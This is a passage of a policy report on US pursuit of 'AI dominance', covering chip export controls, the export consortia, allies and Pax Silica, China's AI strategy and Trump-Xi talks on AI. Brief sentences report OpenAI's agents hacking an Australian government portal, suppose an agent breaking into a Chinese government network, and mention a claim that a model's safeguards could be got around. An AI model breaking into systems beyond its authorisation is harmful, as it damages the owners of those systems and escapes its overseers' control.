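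Commerce has made three concessions to buyers who want to mix suppliers. The first was in the original rules, which require a group to be able to supply all five layers but let a customer buy only some of them.

Another concession allows a foreign company to be the main supplier of hardware or models in exceptional cases, but only for a package sold in its home country. Commerce calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise". The Hindustan Times report instead uses "national champions" for the more than two dozen American companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI, that the administration was expected to name.

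The third concession is the route for single deals, which Commerce said would open for applications on November 30, 2026. A group formed for one foreign project needs to supply only the layers the project requires. According to IT之家, these "on-demand" groups can receive the same kinds of support as the 33 already on the menu, including priority license reviews and help with federal financing. A company that makes only security software could therefore get help with a sale without first finding partners for the other four layers. CNAS had asked for this kind of modular approach in 2025.

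The single-deal route should make American companies more competitive, but it weakens the reason for selling a full stack. Unless the contract forbids it, a customer could buy only American chips and networking equipment and run Alibaba's Qwen models on them. A sale that the US government supported would then also bring users, and perhaps developers, to Alibaba.

Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest another way to reassure buyers: let American companies compete for each project so that customers don't feel locked in to one vendor. This can be compatible with the lock-in theory, which needs customers to stay with American technology in general, not with Salesforce or Microsoft in particular. But several Chinese developers accept requests in the same format as OpenAI, so a customer who can easily switch between American models can often switch to a Chinese one just as easily.

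## Does dominance mean selling chips to rivals or withholding them?

The answer depends on what dominance means. If it means having the largest market share, the United States should sell AI chips to China, because Chinese developers who work on Nvidia's chips have less reason to build for Huawei's. The United States should withhold chips if the goal is to have the most capable models, because each chip sold helps Chinese companies catch up. It should also withhold them if the goal is a military edge or a decisive strategic advantage, since both depend on China being weaker.

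Since 2022, American policy has followed both the advice to sell chips to rivals and the advice to withhold them, sometimes in the same document. By December 2026, the US government was willing to let China buy older chips but not the newest, and China was refusing most of the chips it was allowed to buy.

### The first controls and the Diffusion Framework

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes US export controls. It released its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking on October 7, 2022, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Three weeks earlier, Sullivan had called for as large a lead as possible. In a later statement, BIS described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

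The controls set performance limits, so Nvidia could still sell weaker chips to China. The bureau tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a new chip, the H20, to comply.

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the bureau extended licensing to the whole world with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries:

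- Eighteen allies could buy unlimited numbers of advanced chips.
- China, 22 other countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would normally refuse a license.
- All other countries could buy chips up to a default cap of 790 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), the bureau's measure of chip power.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's H100 at 15,832 TPP, so the cap allowed each country about 50,000 H100s. Governments that made security commitments to the United States could get up to twice as many. American chips would therefore spread around the world, but most countries couldn't build the largest data centers with them.

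The framework never took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The chip industry and several allies had protested against it. But the announcement only began the withdrawal. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that officials had orders not to enforce the rule while the department prepared a formal notice and a replacement. The notice and the replacement both took 18 months.

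### From the H20 to the H200

Trump's policy on China changed several times in 2025. In April Nvidia had to stop shipping the H20 to China, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ ανοίγει τον δρόμο της Nvidia προς την Κίνα* ("Trump opens the way to China for Nvidia"). In the summer he let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue.

By then Beijing was less interested. It warned state-linked companies against buying Nvidia products and urged them to use Chinese alternatives such as Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

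A few weeks later Trump said of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell family, that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States". Taken literally, this would have kept the best American hardware out of the exports program he had created in July. Nvidia had just announced that it would ship 260,000 Blackwell chips to South Korea, and Microsoft had licenses to send some to the United Arab Emirates.

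On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that China could buy the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. The government's share of the money rose to 25%. Commerce carried out the decision in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, on several conditions:

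- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them.
- Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and block unauthorized remote access.

Officials cited both goals to justify the revised policy on chip exports to China. The rule refers to the need to maintain US "technological superiority". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule requires only a modest lead, because its conditions are meant to stop China's computing capabilities from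 exceeding America's.

Világgazdaság's *Trump hatalmasat vált* (2026) ("Trump makes a huge change"), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Under the 50% limit, Nvidia could have filled those orders only after shipping 4 million H200s to American customers.

Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On November 17, Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the latest quarter and had stopped shipping them, but it didn't explain why it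 had stopped.

| Nvidia chip | Power compared with the H200 | Status for China in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | About one-sixth | Allowed with a license, but Nvidia had stopped shipping |
| H200 | Equal | Allowed with a license, but Nvidia had stopped shipping |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.3 times | Banned |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 3.4 times | Banned |

Trump has suggested that the Blackwell ban is temporary. In an interview from Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that in two or three years he would tell Nvidia to "go ahead" and sell Blackwells to China, because American customers would have something better by then. He called the chips already allowed "sort of semi-obsolete", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. His term ends in January 2029, so a successor might have to decide.

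This is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022, which meant keeping a lead of a couple of generations. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin family, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Trump has never called two generations a target, but his chip decisions come closer than any official document to showing how large a lead he considers enough.

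### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent access to them. Data center operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported large numbers of American chips, and some sold the computing power to customers in China over the internet. The Commerce Department had not clearly prohibited this.

On November 16, 2026, the day it named the first 33 export consortia, Commerce filed an interim final rule to close this route. Such rules take effect before the public can comment. This one took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and comments are open until January 19, 2027.

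Under the main provision, a supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States that the supplier knows gives companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 758 H200s or 334 B200s. The limit applies to the total across linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the chips between two buildings. The supplier must also collect information on how the data center screens its customers. If the data center refuses to provide enough, officials will presume that the supplier knew about the access.

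Another provision requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the supplier reports the shipments.

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 5,000 H200s for a data center in Johor. Its supplier would need a license because of the country, but wouldn't need that license if Microsoft owned the data center. If either owner planned to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company, the supplier would need a license under the main provision, because 1,000 H200s come to about 15.8 million TPP.

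Data centers that were already serving such customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license to continue. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance. The rule also formally removes most of the Diffusion Framework, including its control on the trained parameters of closed models.

The rule does not cover chips rented inside the United States, as National Law Review points out, so a Chinese company could still train a model in a Virginia data center. This is ideal if the goal is market share, since the customer uses American chips in an American cloud, but it is a large gap if the goal is to keep a lead in capability.

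The bureau also maintains that its 2023 rules already banned some of these rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier told companies that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this. Companies that relied on that advice may contest the new reading.

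*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), an announcement from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, promises in one sentence to promote American technology worldwide and to keep sensitive technology from misuse. Unusually, it also discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes that disclosure as a sign of a split within the government. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). He added that he understood both sides.

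### The argument for selling

Huang has been the leading advocate of selling to China. He said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argues that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from someone, and that if they can't buy Nvidia's, their money and programmers will go to Huawei, which can then improve its chips and software and compete with American companies in other countries. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports that he repeated this to House members on December 1.

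Two days later, he told senators in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, and that the United States should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. This would let Nvidia sell almost everywhere while still giving the United States a lead, though that lead could be small.

Like Huang's argument, Sacks's 80% target favors selling chips to China, since those sales count toward the American share. The strongest evidence for their position may be that the Chinese government turned away Nvidia chips that its companies had ordered by the million. It would have little reason to do so if using the chips didn't make China dependent on the United States.

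The same evidence suggests that the strategy won't work, because it needs Beijing's consent. By January 2026 Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy, as Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Beijing has pursued its own chips under every version of American policy, including the 2022 controls and Trump's later decisions to allow the H20 again and approve the H200. Its five-year plan from 2026 directs more state money to domestic chips, and in September 2025 Huawei announced plans for several years of new chips.

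Huang could reply that the 2022 controls started this effort and that China would have stayed with Nvidia without them. Nobody can test that claim. His argument may have been right in 2022 but outdated by 2026.

The United States also doesn't need sales to China to reach 80% of global compute, because American-designed chips have probably passed that share already. Nvidia doesn't currently need the sales either. The bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year, but Nvidia expected no loss because other customers were waiting for its chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

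Nvidia also has a financial interest in the argument, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lost influence. He resigned in November over relationships, including one with a former Megaspeed executive, then got his job back after Trump pressed the board. Huang denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, but he told senators that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

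### The argument for withholding

Supporters of export controls base their case on America's lead in AI capability. Rush Doshi, a Georgetown professor who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, argued in December 2025 that compute was America's main advantage, since China was already ahead in electricity and engineers. The Institute for Progress estimated that America would have about ten times China's AI compute in 2026 without H200 exports to China, and at most five times with them. Reporter.gr reported both the argument and the estimate.

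The orders suggest that this estimate was reasonable. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, and China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 2 million H200s would have about doubled its computing power. The actual effect was much smaller, since even 10,000 chips for each of the ten approved buyers would have added only about 5%. In 2026 Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s from narrowing the American lead.

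Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress argued that selling chips to China could undermine the goal used to justify the sales, which is American market share. He predicted that Chinese clouds would use Nvidia chips to run Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and would compete with American companies abroad. If he is right, selling chips increases the American share of the chip market while helping China take the markets for cloud services and models. Officials who want market share would then have to decide which of these markets matters most.

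Much of the disagreement depends on whether demand or production limits Huawei's chip sales. If Huawei had unsold chips, each Nvidia sale might take a customer from it. But if it can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's chips add to China's total. Epoch AI found that memory supply limits Huawei's output, which fits the second case, and Chinese demand for computing power is growing. This is a strong reason to withhold Nvidia's chips for now, as well as the memory and machines Huawei needs to make more of its own. Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American edge. In the longer run, though, withholding Nvidia's chips helps Huawei by forcing customers to learn its software.

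Chinese companies' behavior also suggests that American chips are worth withholding. When the companies couldn't buy the chips, they rented them abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express. The newspaper also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

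But Chinese companies have built models only months behind the best American ones despite four years of controls. Some of that progress apparently relied on smuggled or rented chips, so it is better evidence of gaps in the controls than of what strict controls would achieve.

At Huang's hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the banking committee, rejected Sacks's measure, market share. He said the race was "not simply about market share" but about preserving American "sovereignty and dominance for generations to come", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that no American wanted China's military to use American AI technology against the United States. She and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, have brought the AI Overwatch Act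 into the final talks on the annual defense bill. Its supporters want to keep Blackwell chips out of China by law, which would take the decision away from Trump.

### Can the United States do both?

*Export Controls and Export Promotion*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes combining the two approaches. It describes American strategy as having two pillars, strengthening the AI industry at home and keeping key resources from China, and recommends a third, "strategic promotion". The government would finance data centers abroad, train people to use American AI, and sign trade agreements that encourage countries to rely on American suppliers. In return, buyers would have to meet strong security standards.

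This resolves part of the conflict, because the United States would seek market share in countries it wants as partners while seeking a capability lead over China. A hospital in Kenya that uses an American model adds to US market share without reducing the lead over China. Together, the exports program and the November rule roughly follow this plan.

But chips sold to one group of countries can still serve companies from the other. A Malaysian data center can be both a customer the United States wants and a supplier of computing power to Chinese companies. Under the November rule, it may have to give up its Chinese customers to keep buying American chips. If those customers provide most of its income, it might buy from Huawei instead. Stricter controls protect the capability lead but make American technology less attractive in the markets where the government is trying to sell it.

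The proposal also doesn't settle what to do about China's own market. It takes the export controls as given, which puts the US lead in capability first there and accepts that Chinese developers may build on a separate stack. Officials still have to choose between protecting that lead and keeping Chinese developers on American technology whenever a Chinese company asks to buy a chip.

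## How do allies and China respond to a goal of dominance?

In July 2025 Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS explained why a goal of dominance could put off the allies who are supposed to build on American technology. He wrote that foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies and feared that Washington would use that dependence as leverage, as it had with trade.

Most partners have since bought American AI while also investing in alternatives. China has offered them open-weight models and a role in new international bodies, while pursuing technological leadership of its own.

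Few countries can avoid relying on the United States or China for AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the two countries together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

### The cutoff of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the controls applied to every location outside the United States and to all foreign persons inside it, so Britain and Japan got the same treatment as China. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards.

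CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, argued that Anthropic could have complied only by firing its foreign employees. Instead, the company suspended access for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still working with the government to let more organizations use Mythos 5, including some abroad, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

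The cutoff lasted less than three weeks, but it showed foreign customers that they could lose an American model overnight because of a dispute that didn't involve them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the strategy behind the exports program was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. He probably overstated this, since Commerce chose 33 groups of exporters five months later. Kerry argued more modestly in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that other countries' ambitions to control their own AI, and their frustration with the United States, could hinder American exports.

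Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports a prediction by Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, that much of the world would now lean toward Chinese open-weight models, at least "on the margin". Open-weight models appeal because a bank, for example, can keep running one it has downloaded whatever Washington or Beijing decides, though it still relies on the developer for the next version.

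### Europe

The European Union was hedging before the cutoff. SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026) notes that on June 3 the European Commission published a plan for "technological sovereignty", roughly the ability to run essential technology without another country's permission. The plan includes a second Chips Act, meant to make Europe's semiconductor supply more resilient.

On June 25, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the European Commission joined Pax Silica, the State Department's partnership on AI supply chains. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this, too, as a step toward sovereignty, because cooperation would strengthen European technology and create business for European companies.

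France called the Pax Silica initiative an attempt to "colonize" Europe, according to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*. France and several other states asked whether joining would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investments. The Commission answered that the declaration was political and non-binding, which dealt with the legal worry but also meant that the EU had obtained no enforceable promise of access to American models.

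The EU has also kept its AI Act, the kind of broad regulation that the Trump administration opposes, although Tanner and colleagues report that it postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Raul Brens predicted in 2025, in the Atlantic Council's collection by Brookie and colleagues, that a "buy American, trust American" approach would be unconvincing in countries with their own AI rules. Europe's response so far is milder than Brens's prediction suggests. It cooperates with the US government on supply chains but doesn't want to rely on American goodwill.

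### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates has gone much further in buying American technology. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building with American partners. At full size, it would use 20 times as much power as the data center planned by Shinsegae and Reflection AI in Korea.

The UAE wants a reliable supply of the best chips, and the main obstacle is American fear that they will end up in China. To ease that fear, it has proposed a system to verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The site also credits the UAE with helping to shape Pax Silica's rules by joining early.

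The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the UAE as a traditional US ally that increasingly works with China on AI. It warns that time is running out for American technology to offer a credible alternative.

### India

India was not in the original Pax Silica group but signed the declaration in early 2026. It was promised access to the full AI stack, with no licensing requirements at the time. These terms were better than those of Biden's Diffusion Framework, which would have capped India's chip purchases. At the signing, months before the Anthropic cutoff, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said that "we say no to weaponised dependency", according to Central Chronicle's *US says ‘Pax Silica’ declaration rejects weaponised dependency*.

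India is also funding its own AI capacity. Its government started the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 10,372 crore rupees (a little over $1 billion) for computing power, data, models, startups and training (The Daily Jagran, 2026). That is far too little to match what American companies spend, but it could support models for Indian languages and public services.

India keeps good relations with both camps. In February 2026 it hosted an AI summit where 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed the final declaration. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) notes that the text contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, which helps explain why so many governments could sign it. India later hosted the BRICS summit, where Xi Jinping promoted Chinese alternatives to Western AI.

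### Pax Silica: co-owners or customers?

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The name recalls Pax Romana and Pax Americana, which both describe peace under one dominant power. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed first. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

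The wording of the *Pax Silica Declaration* has become less American and less openly anti-Chinese since December. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the December text, and Lithuania's government has published a later version.

| Subject | December 2025 text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| American leadership | Recalls Trump's call for the US "to lead a new era" of economic diplomacy | No mention of Trump or US leadership |
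| Dependencies to reduce | "Coercive" | "Excessive" |
| Unfair competition | "State-backed overcapacity" | "Overcapacity" |
| Threats to sensitive technology | "Countries or entities of concern" | No particular source of threats |
| Networks to build | "Only trusted" networks | "Trusted" networks |

Governments that trade heavily with China or dislike the idea of American dominance would probably find the softer version easier to sign. In both versions, the signatories promise only to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full AI stack. The United States could therefore cut off access to Fable 5 without breaking this promise.

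At a second summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They supported "pro-innovation" regulation and agreed to explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack". The American exports program rarely lets a foreign company be the main supplier of models or hardware, even though the word "our" suggests shared ownership.

Partners have a share in some projects. The United States planned to contribute $250 million to an investment group with Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). The United States would administer the group, whose members manage as much as $1 trillion in total, though they have not promised to invest that amount.

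Some partners also supply things that American companies can't replace. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory for AI chips. The Netherlands and South Korea are closer to co-owners than a country that only rents an American model, because they could retaliate by withholding these supplies.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean describes a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which Washington makes separate agreements with each partner. He thinks this flexibility lets the United States draw on each country's strengths. The arrangement also leaves partners without a joint vote on American decisions. Bean considers Pax Silica the best available grouping for its purpose, but he finds few tangible results as of summer 2026 and notes that Canada and Mexico are missing from it.

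One of those results is a pilot in Panama for a system that would certify shipments of AI goods and speed them through ports. The State Department wants to spend up to $50 million on it, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

In practice, partners supply and invest in the physical parts of the stack and buy access to the most advanced models. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories want reassurance that they will keep that access. Pax Silica could reassure them, for example by guaranteeing members notice and consultation before a cutoff, but the published texts contain no such assurance.

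### China's counter-offer

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He called for a "symphony of international cooperation" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", The Daily Jagran reports. He urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their own capacity. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the bloc.

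China is also building an institution for this purpose. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Experts in a discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues were unimpressed. No Western country and few African ones had signed, and some of the experts thought the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing models than through diplomacy.

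Those models give China an advantage with governments that distrust both superpowers, because American companies keep their best models closed. But the advantage depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their work, and the experts noticed a shift toward staged releases under commercial pressure.

China also has national goals for AI. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan focuses on domestic use and aims for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. China also uses its supply chain leverage. SEMI Europe reports that China tightened export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, in the same month that the EU joined Pax Silica.

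Like the United States, China wants a leading position in AI and foreign users for its technology. Its policy documents put more emphasis on adoption across the economy than US documents do. Its leaders don't describe the goal as dominance, which makes China's offer easier for other governments to accept in public.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length an essay in which he wrote that the idea of a US-China race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and in important respects still was one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found that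 almost everyone promoting the strong version of this idea was in the West. He thought the real race to AGI was among companies based mostly in the United States.

He also argues that many of these promoters benefit from the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research he co-wrote, describes technology companies invoking China in newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. The promoters' financial interest is a good reason to check their claims, but the claims can still be right.

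Several developments in 2025 suggested the opposite. Amadori and colleagues mention a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in AI and robotics, and reports that Beijing had warned AI leaders not to travel to the United States in case they gave away secrets. Alibaba's chief executive said that AGI was now the company's primary objective. In 2026, experts whose views Tanner and colleagues summarize observed that Chinese companies talked about AGI and superintelligence much as American ones did. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wanted to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

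This shows that Chinese officials consider AI strategically important, which Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't deny. It is weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence. A country could spend 1 trillion yuan on factory robots and chips, or pursue faster military decisions, without trying to build a machine that outthinks humanity.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". It finds less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and no public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. The paper relies partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so it isn't independent confirmation. A government could also hide such a program.

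Beijing's actions on chips are harder to fake than its statements, and they suggest that it expects a long contest. The government kept out most of the Nvidia H200 chips that Chinese companies had ordered. If it expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the world within a few years, it would probably have let them in. It seems to care more about building an industry that doesn't need Nvidia.

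Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about Chinese government policy, at least so far, but his claim fits the leading Chinese companies less well. US actions could also make it outdated. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold, and officials in Beijing can read an American policy of "global AI dominance" as a reason to start racing.

### The Trump-Xi meetings

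Trump and Xi spoke publicly about AI at the White House on September 24, 2026. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026), it was the first time they had jointly addressed warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper interpreted as opposing guardrails.

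The United States nevertheless announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after the summit, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese government network and Beijing had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. OpenAI's agents had already hacked an Australian government portal (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

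The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

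On November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He added that SI was "almost completely good" but had some "bad elements" that needed careful management.

### Does cooperation fit a goal of dominance?

Trump's positions are easier to reconcile if he objects to who makes the rules. In a deal with Xi, he can negotiate each term and leave if he dislikes the result, while at the United Nations the United States is one of 193 members. His administration sent only working-level officials to the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. But Trump's words at APEC went further than an objection to who makes the rules, because guardrails of any kind are meant to "control" something.

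How much cooperation the United States can accept also depends on what dominance means. A channel for communicating about incidents wouldn't take customers away from American companies or slow their research. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 while both were building more nuclear missiles. Keeping humans involved in military decisions is harder to combine with a military edge, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Neither side can easily check what software the other is running, either.

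Limits on frontier models would conflict most with dominance. Limits that froze each country's position might be compatible with a US lead, but China would have little reason to accept second place permanently. Limits would be incompatible with seeking a decisive strategic advantage, because they would be meant to stop either country from building AI powerful enough to provide one. Calling the goal "dominance" may hurt the prospects of even modest proposals, since Chinese officials can suspect that any limit the US suggests is meant to hold China back.

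Allies have their own reason to worry about these talks. The dialogue is between two governments, so Europe, India and the Gulf states could end up subject to guardrails they didn't help write.

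## How does dominance differ from deterrence and superiority?

Deterrence requires only that a rival decide not to attack. Two countries can deter each other, and each can estimate how many weapons that takes. Superiority requires the rival to stay behind, so only one country can have it. Dominance, as US military planners have used the word, means the rival can't effectively resist.

Trump's goal for AI doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because much of what his officials call AI dominance is about selling chips and software. But Chinese officials can't know which kind of dominance the United States will seek, and the strongest kind would leave China defenseless.

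| Goal | What the rival must do | When the US has achieved it | Can a rival have it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by assured destruction | Refrain from attacking | When the weapons that survive an attack could destroy the attacker's society | Yes |
| Nixon's "sufficiency" | Refrain from attacking | When US forces meet four written criteria | Yes |
| Nuclear superiority | Stay behind | While the US has the stronger force | No |
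| Primacy | Give up on becoming an equal | While no equal exists | No |
| Full-spectrum dominance | Lose any fight | When US forces can defeat anyone in any kind of operation | No |
| AI dominance | Depends on the reading | No official answer | Depends on the reading |

### Deterrence and assured destruction

Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, planned American nuclear forces around two ideas. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* defines *assured destruction* as the "clear and unmistakable ability" to destroy Soviet or Chinese society "even after a surprise attack". *Damage limiting* is the ability to reduce the harm an enemy could do to the United States and its allies.

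Assured destruction depends on a *second strike*, retaliation with the weapons that survive an enemy's attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider the ability to launch one a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Whichever country attacked first could expect the other to destroy it.

This policy limited how many weapons the United States needed. McNamara's department judged that the threat of killing a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry would be enough. Once the surviving weapons could do that, more weapons added little. The Soviet Union could have the same ability without weakening the American one.

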